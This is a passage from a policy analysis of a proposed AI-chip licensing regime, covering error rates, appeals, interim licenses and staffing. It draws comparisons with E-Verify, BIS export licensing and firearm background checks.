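The calculations so far mostly assume that chips fail independently, but many chips would run the same firmware and answer the same landmarks, so a single fault could make many of them fail at once. An average failure rate of 0.1 percent could mean 5,000 failures every quarter, or none for 99 quarters and then 500,000 in the hundredth, after a faulty firmware release reached a tenth of the fleet. A licensor with only enough reviewers for 5,000 failures a quarter would be overwhelmed by 500,000.

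List updates carry a similar risk. If the software wrongly matched a lawful investment fund to a newly restricted one with nearly the same name, it could flag every operator in which the lawful fund held shares. Ten wrongly flagged operators of average size would together have 50 sites and 125,000 chips.

In 2025, a technical fault in E-Verify affected Social Security mismatches that employers referred between April 9 and May 5 (E-Verify, 2025). Some workers may have wrongly received final nonconfirmations even though they had gone to a Social Security office to resolve the mismatch. *E‑Verify Alert Regarding Mismatch Case Issue* (2025), posted by the American Immigration Lawyers Association, advised employers not to dismiss anyone because of those results. It is dated May 19, 40 days after the first affected referrals.

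Such a warning can work because an employer has to act before the worker loses the job. But a chip halts on its own when its license runs out, so the licensor would have to notice the fault and issue new files before then. This is another reason for operators to apply a month early.

A sudden rise in failures is easy to see. If 5,000 independent failures per quarter were normal, the total would usually vary by only about 70 from one quarter to the next. Real failures are not fully independent, so they would vary more, but 50,000 in a quarter, nearly all in chips with the same firmware, would almost certainly have a common cause. The software could then stop proposing refusals for that group and give its chips a four-week renewal while engineers investigated. Inspectors should visit some of those sites afterward, in case a smuggler took advantage of the confusion.

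Faults that wrongly approve people are harder to notice. *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that E-Verify had confirmed about 613,000 people in fiscal year 2019 without validating their driver's licenses or state identity cards. Some queries to the license database had timed out or returned an error code, and the system confirmed the workers anyway. USCIS didn't detect the errors for at least a year, until the auditors found them.

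The auditors found another fault in the score that E-Verify uses when it can't locate a noncitizen's immigration documents. The score estimates how well the worker's details match government records, and USCIS officials said a worker needs at least 50 percent to be confirmed. Over about six months, the system confirmed nearly 3,000 people who scored less, including more than 2,700 who scored zero. USCIS never established the exact cause.

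A chip licensor should never treat a check that returned no answer as a pass. Treating it as a failure would punish honest operators whenever a server broke down, so the software should repeat the check and, if necessary, renew the licenses for a short term.

USCIS had planned to set the minimum at 70 percent, but lowered it to 50 percent because managers wanted fewer cases to go to staff. A licensor with too few reviewers would be tempted to lower its minimum too. That might be reasonable, but only if the licensor measured how many more wrongful renewals resulted. DHS OIG recommended a study to set the right minimum, and a test of the whole system's accuracy at least once a year.

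### Estimating wrongful renewals

Wrongful renewals are harder to detect than wrongful denials. An operator whose chips have been wrongly stopped will complain within hours, but one that wrongly received a renewal will keep quiet. The licensor may learn of the error months later from a seizure or an informant, or never, so the number of wrongful renewals it discovers is only a minimum. Westat had the same difficulty evaluating E-Verify. It could count authorized workers who cleared up a mismatch, but had to use a statistical model to estimate how many unauthorized workers the system had confirmed.

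A chip licensor could do better by inspecting a random sample of the sites it had renewed. Suppose it renews 1,942 sites automatically in a quarter, as in the example, and inspectors visit 250 of them. If they find diverted chips at three, the best estimate for all 1,942 is

3 / 250 × 1,942 ≈ 23 sites

With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to nearly 70. The estimate also assumes that inspectors always recognize diversion. If they recognized it at only 78 percent of the sites where it had happened, the best estimate would rise to 30.

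In the example, two of the renewed sites have diverted chips, and there is a 76 percent chance that inspectors visiting 250 sites would find neither. Finding no diversion would be reassuring but not conclusive, because up to about 22 diverting sites could still be among those renewed. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two, inspectors would have to visit about 1,500 sites. Random inspection can therefore show that wrongful renewals aren't common, but it can't reliably count a handful of them. Combining results from several years would narrow the range if smuggling stayed at about the same level.

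The licensor would have to keep these results separate from those of visits prompted by tips or suspicious files. Such visits are likely to uncover more diversion, so including them would overstate the overall rate.

It could check refusals in a similar way. A second reviewer could decide a random sample of refused files without knowing the first result, and someone would investigate any disagreements. This would reveal some mistakes that operators never complained about, perhaps because the operators were small or didn't understand the notice.

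### What export licensing can show

Export licensing provides much less evidence about errors. Based on the ratings that the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reports for BIS's Russia and Belarus checks, about 6 percent of the checks involved a violation if every unverified case was innocent, and about 20 percent did if every unverified case was a violation.

Even a precise figure would describe only the shipments that BIS staff chose to check, which were fewer than 1 percent of exported items each year. A random sample of that size might have been enough to estimate the rate for all exports, but staff looked for suspicious shipments and kept no records of the analysis behind their choices, so nobody can estimate that rate from the results. The auditors concluded that BIS has "no real ability" to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

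Enforcement cases could show which approvals were mistakes, but they take too long to guide routine decisions. Of the 290 cases relating to Russia or Belarus that BIS opened during the two years the auditors reviewed, only seven had closed. The auditors noted that a case generally takes four to five years. A chip licensor would renew a site 16 to 20 times in that period.

There is even less evidence about wrongful refusals. Post-shipment checks cover only goods that were shipped, so they can't show whether BIS turned away an honest buyer. The number of denied applications wouldn't show how many of the denials were mistaken either.

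## Appeals

If the licensor wrongly refuses a renewal, the operator needs a way to get the decision changed, preferably before its chips stop. If the mistake is only in the records, such as a registry entry that staff forgot to update, someone can correct the record and run the rules again. In a reconsideration, the same reviewer looks at the decision again, perhaps with new evidence. In an appeal, someone else reviews the decision and can reverse it. In a lawsuit, a judge decides whether the licensor acted lawfully, which is a different question from whether the chips were in the right place.

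### What a refused exporter can do now

A chip licensor could copy a procedure from export licensing. *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation on license applications, requires the bureau to write to an applicant within five days of deciding to deny a license. The notice must state the legal basis, any changes that would lead the bureau to reconsider, the name of an official who can discuss the case, and the applicant's right to appeal. It must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow.

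The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS announces by the 45th day that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final without further notice. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau, or to an official the Under Secretary chooses. The appellant must submit a full written argument and can request an informal hearing, normally in Washington, which the Under Secretary may refuse. The Under Secretary must give written reasons for the decision, which is final.

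This appeal procedure is closer to reconsideration than to independent review. The head of BIS reportedly insists on being able to veto nearly every license, so an exporter may be appealing to someone who has already seen the case. A chip licensor should at least bar anyone who worked on a refusal from deciding the appeal.

The Under Secretary must decide an appeal within "a reasonable time," with no set number of days. Disagreements between government agencies have firmer deadlines. If the Defense Department objects to a license that BIS wants to approve, the chair of an interagency committee has 14 days to decide. A higher committee then has 11 days, and a review board another 11, after which the department can appeal to the President.

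These times may suit an exporter that is waiting to ship something, but they fit badly with chips that are already running. Suppose an operator applies on day 61 of a 91-day license and, in the quickest possible case, gets a notice of refusal the same day. BIS's deadlines would then produce this timetable:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 61 | The licensor gives notice that it intends to refuse |
| 81 | Last day to respond |
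| 91 | The license runs out and the chips halt |
| 106 | The refusal becomes final |
| 151 | Last day to appeal |

The chips would already have been off for 15 days when the licensee received a final refusal it could appeal. Shorter deadlines would help, but a reviewer also needs some of the 30 days between application and expiry, so a contested case will often still be undecided when the license expires.

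Appealing an export decision doesn't suspend it unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. Even a stay might not help when a chip's license renewal is refused, because pausing the refusal doesn't create the license file the chip needs to run.

### Going to court

A lawsuit would probably not help much either. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets the procedures most federal agencies must follow and gives people a general right to challenge agency decisions in court. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 4821* (2024), part of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts export control from these rules, with two narrow exceptions. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 had already shielded the Commerce Department from ordinary court review.

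Courts can still hear a claim that an agency acted "ultra vires," or beyond its legal powers. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes judges using this review for the Postal Service, which is also exempt from the APA but must still obey other statutes.

Such claims are hard to win. The Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in 2020 after concluding that it used forced labor. The company disputed this and asked the department for relief, but stayed on the list, according to the D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court. The company then sued, but a district judge refused to suspend the listing because the ultra vires claim was unlikely to succeed, and the appeals court agreed. An operator who complained that a landmark had measured its location incorrectly would have an even weaker claim, because an agency can get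 a fact wrong while staying within its powers.

Most operators in a regime for exported chips would be foreign. Part 756 lets "any person directly and adversely affected," American or foreign, appeal within BIS. But in export licensing the exporter has to hold the license, so when BIS refuses one, the foreign data center awaiting the chips may have to show that the refusal affected it directly. An operating license would avoid this problem because the operator would be the applicant.

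When the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply, a company might instead claim a constitutional right to due process. Foreign companies without a substantial presence in the United States may be unable to make that claim.

Foreign companies have a better chance of a hearing where Congress has left ordinary review in place. The Chinese drone maker DJI challenged the Defense Department's decision to designate it a Chinese military company. DJI lost, but the law firm White & Case concluded that such designations can still be challenged, and that the quality of a company's records can determine whether the review is meaningful.

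### Secret evidence

Refusals are hardest to contest when they rest on evidence the operator can't see. Suppose an intelligence agency reports that the fund behind an operator's new owner is working for a Chinese military supplier. Under BIS's rules, the refusal notice could leave out anything whose disclosure would harm national security, so the operator might learn only that its ownership was a concern. If the case reached a court, the government could show the classified report to the judge alone.

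Moloney (2025) criticizes the Entity List for poor transparency, long delays and limited court review. Judges sometimes demand a better explanation. In October 2025, Judge John Bates found that BIS had not adequately justified withholding documents about its listing of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). That dispute arose under the Freedom of Information Act, and an operator that used the same process to learn why its chips had stopped would face a long wait.

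A licensor could often say which fact it doubts without revealing how it knows. If it wrote, "We are not satisfied that we know who controls this fund," the operator would at least know to name the fund's investors. A lawyer with a security clearance could also examine the secret report for the operator, but couldn't discuss it with the operator. If appeals against refusals based on secret evidence almost never succeeded, that might mean the evidence was good or only that nobody could challenge it.

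Most refusals shouldn't need secret evidence. The licensor can send the operator its location readings, cycle counts and inspection results along with the decision.

### When a renewal is still pending at expiry

Most holders of US federal licenses have a protection that the export control statute doesn't provide. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code (2017), part of the Administrative Procedure Act, if a licensee applies for renewal on time and with sufficient information, a license for a continuing activity "does not expire until the application has been finally determined by the agency." The agency must also generally give the licensee written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing a license.

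Individual agencies have their own versions. The eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application* gives the general rule for nuclear licenses, which protects a licensee that applies at least 30 days before expiry. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation pending action on renewal application* lets Federal Communications Commission licenses, such as those for broadcasting, continue "without further action by the Commission" until it decides. This doesn't count as a finding that the licensee is serving the public interest.

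The export control statute excludes sections 553 through 559, so the rule in section 558 would not cover chip licenses issued under that statute, even though running a data center is a continuing activity. BIS's regulations also allow it to revoke any export license without notice. A licensor acting under the same statute could therefore let licenses expire before reading the renewal applications.

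Congress could prevent this by writing a pending-renewal rule into the law that created the regime. If it created the regime outside the export control statute, section 558 would presumably apply anyway. The law should also specify whether the protection lasts through an appeal, because under BIS's rules a denial becomes "final" on the 45th day, but the Under Secretary's later decision on an appeal is also "final".

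A clear legal right to keep operating would not by itself keep a chip running. A broadcaster whose license continues by law can leave the transmitter on, but a chip halts when its countdown reaches zero, whatever the legal status of its license. The licensor would have to sign a new file, so a rule that normally protects people when an agency fails to act would depend on the agency acting. The safest arrangement would be for software to release short-term files whenever a complete, timely application was still undecided a few days before expiry.

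This matters because delays are likely. BIS must normally resolve an export application or refer it to the President within 90 days, which is about the length of a quarterly license. Time spent waiting for the applicant's answers or checking a buyer abroad can be excluded from the 90 days. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that processing times are at their highest level in more than 30 years. Exporters can plan around some of the delay because an export license usually lasts four years.

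### Firearm background checks as a measured example

The FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which checks gun buyers, provides figures on both appeals and undecided cases. Federal, state and local agencies received about 25 million applications for firearm transfers and permits in 2020, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2019–2020* (2023). The number of checks then fell for five years in a row, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*.

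A dealer submits the buyer's details, and NICS searches three databases for records that would make the sale illegal. The dealer then gets an answer of "proceed," "denied," or "delayed," the last meaning that someone has to look further, according to the Department of Justice's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022* (2024). Giffords, a group that campaigns for gun control, reports in *Background Check Procedures* that more than 90 percent of checks produce an answer within minutes. Federal, state and local agencies together refused about 1.5 percent of applications in 2019, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

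The FBI issued 116,587 denials in 2023 and received 22,615 appeals, about one for every five denials. By the end of the year it had overturned 6,263 of the denials under appeal (28 percent), upheld 12,406 and left 3,946 unresolved, according to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024). In 2024 it overturned 5,492 out of 23,613 (23 percent).

The 6,263 reversals equal about 5 percent of the year's denials. The share of appeals that succeeded, about a quarter, overstates the error rate for all denials because people who know they are eligible are more likely to appeal. The true error rate could be higher than 5 percent, since some wrongly denied buyers never appeal, or lower, since some of the appeals may concern denials from earlier years.

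The FBI also counts the reasons for reversals. In 27 percent of them, fingerprints showed that the buyer was not the person in the record, and in another 22 percent the state record was incomplete. The FBI attributed only about 8 percent to its own incorrect decisions, so most successful appeals corrected the data rather than anyone's judgment. A chip licensor could probably avoid many appeals by letting operators see and correct their registry entries before each renewal.

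Some gun buyers are repeatedly mistaken for a prohibited buyer with the same name. They can submit fingerprints and receive a personal identification number that prevents further mix-ups, according to *I keep getting wrongfully denied for a firearms license* from ATF, the federal firearms agency. A chip licensor would need a similar process. Without one, an operator whose director shares a name with someone on a sanctions list could have to correct the same mistake four times a year.

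The FBI has 60 days to decide an appeal. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Firearm Due Process Protection Act of 2025* (2025), the Republican majority objected that buyers have no way to enforce this deadline. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that according to FBI staff every challenge gets a response in time. The staff said simple cases usually take up to 14 business days and the others an average of 45 calendar days. But a response can leave the matter open, as in 3,001 cases in 2024 in which the FBI cleared the original problem but found another that it couldn't resolve.

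Gun buyers who are wrongly denied can also sue for an order that corrects the record or approves the sale. The committee's bill would require a hearing within 30 days and make the government prove that the buyer was ineligible. Chip operators would have no comparable right under the export control statute.

If a 2,500-chip site stood idle for 45 days during an appeal, it would lose 2.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost the operator $5.4 million.

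If NICS has not given a dealer a final answer after three business days, federal law lets the dealer decide whether to complete the sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms*. Some states require a longer wait. The FBI keeps working on the case, and in 2023 it sent ATF 3,139 denials in which the buyer might already have had the gun. The rule became controversial after the 2015 mass shooting at a church in Charleston because the attacker had bought a pistol while his check was unresolved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*.

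Everytown Research, part of another gun control group, analyzed FBI figures for 2015 through 2019. Of the checks that took more than three business days but ended within 90 days, 5.3 percent involved illegal sales. The FBI denied 1.3 percent of the checks that got an immediate answer. The slower checks were about four times as likely to involve a prohibited buyer, but nearly 95 percent of them did not.

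### An interim license during an appeal

A licensor could issue an interim license, a short one that keeps the chips running while someone decides the appeal. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Some refusals will be wrong. In the running example, reviewers refuse about four honest sites each quarter, along with 16 that have diverted chips.
2. An appeal will often take longer than the license has left.
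3. A later victory doesn't repair the damage. The operator can't recover the lost computing time, and its customers may have gone elsewhere.
4. A few more weeks of computing add little risk, because the operator has already had the chips for months and an interim license ends by itself.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is much weaker, because a diverter also gets more time and has good reason to appeal just to get it. If all 20 refused sites received 28-day interim licenses, the honest ones would get about 6.7 million chip-hours and the diverting ones about 27 million.

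Before a reviewer has looked at the flagged files, about 40 of the 58 flagged sites are run by honest operators. Automatically extending licenses until the first review would therefore mostly help honest operators, while extending them through every later appeal would mostly help diverters.

How much a diverter gains also depends on what it has done. If it sold 25 chips, the licensor can leave those out of the interim license, and the other 2,475 can keep running as usual. But if the operator is secretly renting the whole site to a forbidden customer, an interim license gives that customer another four weeks with 2,500 chips, perhaps enough to finish a training run.

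The licensor should consider why it refused to renew the licenses. In a dispute over records or a slow network connection, it could license every chip whose location it can confirm. In a dispute over a customer, it could require the operator to suspend that customer's access and let an auditor check the logs. An operator that had refused an inspection or shown inspectors fake servers should get no licenses.

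The licensor could borrow a standard of proof for interim licenses from another Commerce Department licensing rule, the one for private remote-sensing satellites. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant that has waited 60 days can ask for its license. The Secretary then has three days to grant it, unless there is "specific, credible evidence" that the applicant won't comply or both sides agree to more time. Under that test, a bank record showing payments from a forbidden customer would be enough to stop a site during an appeal, but a vague suspicion wouldn't.

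Ending an interim chip license is easier than reversing a gun sale that went ahead by default, because nobody has to retrieve the chips. The licensor could release the license files weekly, using up to four fuses per chip, and stop as soon as the operator lost its appeal. It should also set a deadline of perhaps 28 days for deciding the appeal, and grant a second interim license only if the licensor caused the delay.

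### How many appeals to expect

The checks in the example wrongly flag about 160 site renewals a year and correctly flag 72. If the licensor refused every flagged renewal without further review, it could face up to about 230 appeals a year. If reviewers looked at the flags first, the licensor would refuse about 80 renewals, roughly 16 of them wrongly.

If operators appealed refusals as rarely as gun buyers do, 80 refusals would produce about 16 appeals. Operators with millions of dollars at stake would surely appeal more often, so the licensor should plan for closer to 80.

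Appeals would average only one or two a week, but they wouldn't arrive evenly. A single false match with a restricted company could lead to appeals over 50 sites at once. Whoever hears the appeals should decide the common question once and apply the answer to all 50.

Disputes over individual chips could be more numerous. If operators contested 1 percent of the 20,000 chip-level cases expected each year, that would add 200 disputes. Most would concern a wrongly recorded repair or move, so the licensor should let registry staff correct the entry and release the file the same day, without a formal appeal.

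## Staff, money and time compared with export licensing

The licensor has to find people to review referred files, visit sites and hear appeals. A skeptic could argue that no agency would ever have enough of them:

1. Licensing millions of chips means making millions of decisions a year.
2. Each decision takes about as much work as an export license.
3. Governments decide only tens of thousands of export licenses a year.
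4. So no government could run the regime.

The claim about millions of decisions is true only if the licensor decides on each chip separately. If it decides by site, the example fleet's 20 million license files need 8,000 decisions a year. The claims about the work involved and the limits of existing agencies are harder to judge, because they depend on how export licensing works in practice.

### How much work an export license takes

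BIS has nine days for a first look at an application. It can then refer the application to other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend a decision. The whole process, including any dispute between departments, is normally supposed to fit within the 90-day limit. The nine-day and 30-day periods come from *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

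Agencies that review export licenses have trouble sharing information, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). BIS processes applications in an unclassified computer system, and the other departments receive them through a classified one. Few people outside BIS can open the separate classified website that holds background reports on foreign companies, and Energy Department officials didn't always know a report existed. Officials sometimes recommended denying an application just to start the dispute process, because BIS shares more information at that stage. A licensor could avoid many of these problems by giving every reviewer the same renewal file.

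BIS apparently doesn't know how many hours an application takes. GAO found that it counts its applications but doesn't measure the time each task requires or the staff it needs. A rough estimate is still possible. Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licensing, had 218 positions in fiscal 2024. If each person works 1,600 hours a year, the 37,943 applications BIS processed in fiscal 2023 took

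218 × 1,600 / 37,943 ≈ 9 hours each

BIS must spend less time per application than the estimate, since the same staff also write rules and classify products. But the estimate leaves out the time that the Defense, Energy and State departments spend, so the government's total could be higher.

Most renewals should take much less work than an export license application. An export license usually concerns a new transaction, while a licensor renewing a site's licenses will have reviewed the same chips, owners and customers three months earlier. If nothing important has changed, software can renew the licenses without a reviewer.

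The first round of licensing would take more work than renewal, because the licensor has no earlier files to compare with. If it spent 40 hours on each of the 400 operators and 20 on each of the 2,000 sites, it would need 56,000 hours, or 35 people for a year. Ten reviewers would take three and a half years. The licensor would have to hire temporary staff or bring operators into the regime gradually.

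### Why BIS slowed down

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000, taking 38 days on average. BIS describes 62 days as "significantly less than the 90-day statutory benchmark" and points out that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025.

A person familiar with the agency told Transport Topics that another reason was a 15 percent fall in applications between 2024 and 2025. Two other people said the number of licenses processed fell by roughly 25 percent. If that is right, BIS processed about 40,700 in 2024. If it also received about that many in 2024, it received about 34,600 in 2025 and processed roughly 4,100 fewer than it received. At the 2025 rate, about 4,100 applications would have arrived during the shutdown. The fall in applications and the shutdown could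 therefore together account for the whole drop in the number processed.

The 43-day shutdown was too short to explain the longest waits. CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026, and 56 percent of respondents said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, surveyed 31 companies in July. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports that 31 percent of them had licenses that had been pending for one to two years.

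Exporters and former officials blame the agency's leadership and the loss of experienced staff. Transport Topics found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. It also reports that officers were told early in 2025 to suspend all license processing, and that the pause lasted months. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause in licensing.

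In a July letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether staff losses had caused the delays and whether Kessler was reviewing applications himself (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS presents its closer scrutiny as an improvement and says it has ended the previous administration's "rubber-stamping" of applications.

Neither account fits the timing well. The average was already 60 days in 2024, before the shutdown, the departures and Kessler's appointment, so most of the increase from 38 to 62 days must have an earlier cause, which BIS's report doesn't identify.

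The 62-day average also covers only the applications BIS has decided. An application that has been waiting for a year doesn't count until BIS decides it, so the average can stay steady while difficult cases pile up. That may be one reason the surveys report much longer waits than the official figures. Another is who answered them. CSIS received 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor companies, and acknowledges that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Companies that listed China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others.

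A chip licensor should probably expect its hard cases to resemble those of the semiconductor companies more than the average export application.

### Whether tens of thousands is a limit

The number of licenses an agency decides depends partly on how many people apply. BIS processed 24,782 applications in fiscal 2013 and 53 percent more in fiscal 2023, while Export Administration grew by only one position between 2013 and 2024. By the same rough method, the time available per application fell from 14 hours to 9. The staff may have become more efficient or looked at each application less closely. 30,500 is therefore not a fixed ceiling. Adding 8,000 renewals would increase BIS's caseload by about a quarter.

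BIS is poorly prepared to plan for the increase. GAO found that BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, covering fiscal 2018 through 2022, and that its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after fiscal 2017. BIS produced another assessment in March 2024 and said it had used a staffing model, but the material it gave GAO didn't include the model. Officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan.

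Britain decides fewer export licenses and also struggles to meet its deadlines. The Export Control Joint Unit, part of the British trade department, made 10,921 decisions on standard individual licenses in 2025, issuing 95 percent and refusing 5 percent, according to its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). The example fleet's 8,000 renewals would equal almost three-quarters of that caseload.

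The unit aims to process 70 percent of standard applications within 20 working days and 99 percent within 60. In 2025 it processed 53 percent of those in its new computer system within 20 days and 91 percent within 60. For those still handled in the old system, the figures were 51 and 72 percent. The unit blames the delays on more complex cases, new sanctions and running two computer systems during the changeover. A chip licensor should therefore avoid replacing its software in the same year that it adds a large group of new operators.

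Britain also issues "open" licenses, which let one exporter make many shipments, generally in unlimited quantities and for up to five years. It issued 247 open individual licenses in 2025. Like a site renewal, each one replaces many separate decisions.

### How many reviewers renewal would need

The number of reviewers depends on how many decisions there are, how many of them software refers to a person, and how long each referral takes:

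reviewers = decisions per year × share referred × hours per file / 1,600

Suppose the software refers 10 percent of the 8,000 site renewals and each referred file takes 20 hours. The licensor needs

8,000 × 0.10 × 20 / 1,600 = 10 reviewers

Having people review every site renewal would take 100 reviewers. Reviewing every chip separately would take 250,000, more than 400 times the number of funded positions at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in fiscal 2024.

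The figure of 20 hours per referred file is an assumption. It is fairly generous, at more than twice the estimate for an export application, but referred files would be the hard ones. The licensor might settle a question about a late inspection in an hour and spend 60 hours on a chain of holding companies.

The 10 percent share is also an assumption. The checks in the earlier example would flag about 230 renewals a year, and a random 2 percent sample of clean files would add up to 160. Together these are about 5 percent of all renewals, so the 10 percent share allows for about 400 more files that raise questions, such as a change of ownership, but aren't suspicious.

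The table shows how many reviewers the example fleet would need under other assumptions.

| Share of site renewals referred | 10 hours per file | 20 hours per file | 60 hours per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 30% | 15 | 30 | 90 |
| 100% | 50 | 100 | 300 |

Even the worst case in the table would take about half the staff of BIS, which had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024. Reviewing every site by hand would be expensive and slow, but possible.

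A worldwide regime would cover at least four times as many chips. If sites were the same size, it would process 32,000 renewals a year, slightly more than all the export applications BIS processed in 2025. At a 10 percent referral rate, 40 reviewers could handle these renewals. Monthly renewals would triple the number of decisions, but probably not the number of referrals, because a new owner would still need only one investigation.

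The program's growth could be a bigger problem than its initial size. If the number of sites grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, which is probably about how fast chip sales grow, a staff of ten reviewers would have to grow to 41 within three years. By comparison, Export Administration's staff hardly grew over eleven years.

The staffing estimate depends most on how long the licensor spends on each chip-level case. The 20,000 such cases expected each year would occupy about six people at half an hour each, or 250 people at 20 hours each. The licensor has enough staff to fully investigate a missing rack, but not to treat every broken chip like an export application.

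### Inspectors, engineers and other staff

Reviewers would be a small part of the staff. The next table estimates the rest for the example fleet. The hours are assumptions. For example, the 48 hours for an inspection allow two people three days each to travel, test the chips and write a report.

| Work | Cases per year | Hours per case | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing referred renewals | 800 | 20 | 10 |
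| Advice from other departments | 800 | 15 | 8 |
| Problems with individual chips | 20,000 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Auditing usage reports | 800 | 20 | 10 |
| Inspecting each site once a year | 2,000 | 48 | 60 |
| Deciding appeals | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| Engineers and system operators | – | – | 25 |
| Managers, lawyers and support | – | – | 30 |
| **Total** | | | **about 150** |

The 25 engineers would maintain the registry, the location servers and the signing system. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, or between five and six employees, so two such posts would occupy almost half of the engineers.

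The licensor's 60 inspectors make up 40 percent of its staff and outnumber the reviewers six to one. If it made only 500 visits a year, it would need 15 inspectors. Better software for judging renewal files would save much less, because inspectors would still have to visit the buildings.

GAO's figures imply that Congress gave BIS about $190 million in fiscal 2024, or $325,000 per funded position, including rent, computers and travel. At that rate, 150 people would cost about $49 million a year. Location servers could add as much as $12.5 million, for a total of about $61 million, or $12 per chip. The total could be higher, because inspectors who work abroad may cost more than the average BIS employee.

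If people reviewed all 8,000 renewals and the other departments advised on every one, the total would rise to about 310 staff and $113 million a year, which is still only about $23 per chip. Reviewing every chip separately would cost more than $80 billion a year for the reviewers alone.

### Waiting time

An export application that gets around nine hours of BIS's time takes 62 days to process, so it spends most of those days waiting. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait only if the application is waiting for a reviewer. If it is waiting for another department, a policy decision or a signature from the head of the agency, extra reviewers will only increase the number of applications waiting at that stage.

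The export licensing timetable would be too slow for a quarterly license. If an operator applied 30 days before its license expired, and the licensor took nine days to ask other departments for advice, the departments' 30-day deadline to reply would fall nine days after the chips stopped. The licensor could instead refer any application that needs advice on the first day and give departments two weeks to reply. If a department missed that deadline, the licensor could decide without its advice or grant a short extension.

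With 800 referrals a year and an average wait of 62 days, about 136 sites with 340,000 chips would be waiting for a decision at any moment. An average wait of 14 days would reduce that to about 31 sites. Every site that is still waiting when its license expires needs either an extension or a way to operate without its chips.

The licensor also needs spare capacity for sudden rule changes, because ordinary referrals would fully occupy ten reviewers. If a new ownership rule required a 20-hour review of all 400 operators, ten people would need six months, even if they did nothing else. The licensor could borrow trained reviewers from other agencies or start with the riskiest operators and extend the others' licenses, but it would have to arrange this in advance.

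### Private auditors

Private companies could do much of the inspecting. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. The auditor might be an accounting firm, a testing company such as SGS or Bureau Veritas, or a new specialist. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize an auditor that didn't carry it out.

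Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year. The example fleet would need 4,200 inspections a year, at a cost of $12.5 million. Grunewald also estimates that BIS would need 6 to 14 people to run the program, but calls this figure highly uncertain.

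The detection estimate assumes that auditors visit sites with more chips more often. This works well if a few very large data centers hold most of the chips, but the sites in the example fleet are all the same size, with 400 sites per million chips. If auditors chose sites at random, 70 visits a month would reach only about 65 percent of them in six months. Visiting every site in turn would take just under six months, but operators would soon learn when to expect the next visit.

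The estimated cost is about $3,000 per inspection, compared with nearly $10,000 for the government inspections in the staffing table. Grunewald calls the estimate an upper bound because competition would encourage auditors to find cheaper methods. That seems optimistic for license renewals, because an auditor who has to switch on servers and test dozens of chips will need more time than one who counts the servers and looks closely at a few.

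The more serious problem is that the auditor works for the company it is checking, so it may lose business by reporting missing chips and attract more by being lenient. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one of the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Grunewald would also let manufacturers become auditors, which could leave a company checking its own customers.

BIS could reduce auditors' conflict of interest by choosing the auditor for each site and changing it every year or two. Operators would pay into a common fund, so an auditor's income wouldn't depend on pleasing any one of them. Government inspectors could also repeat a random 5 percent of the audits without warning. These 210 visits a year would occupy about six inspectors. If an auditor falsified ten reports, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one would be rechecked. To deter cheating, losing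 accreditation would have to cost an auditor more than it could earn by cheating.

With these safeguards, private auditors could replace most of the 60 government inspectors. The number of people doing inspections might not fall, but the government wouldn't have to recruit and pay them all.

### Budgets and fees

BIS may soon have much more money. It requested a $215 million increase for fiscal 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team and add specialized engineers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee included the full increase in its bill, for a total of $450 million. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft with $414.2 million, still 76 percent more than in fiscal 2026.

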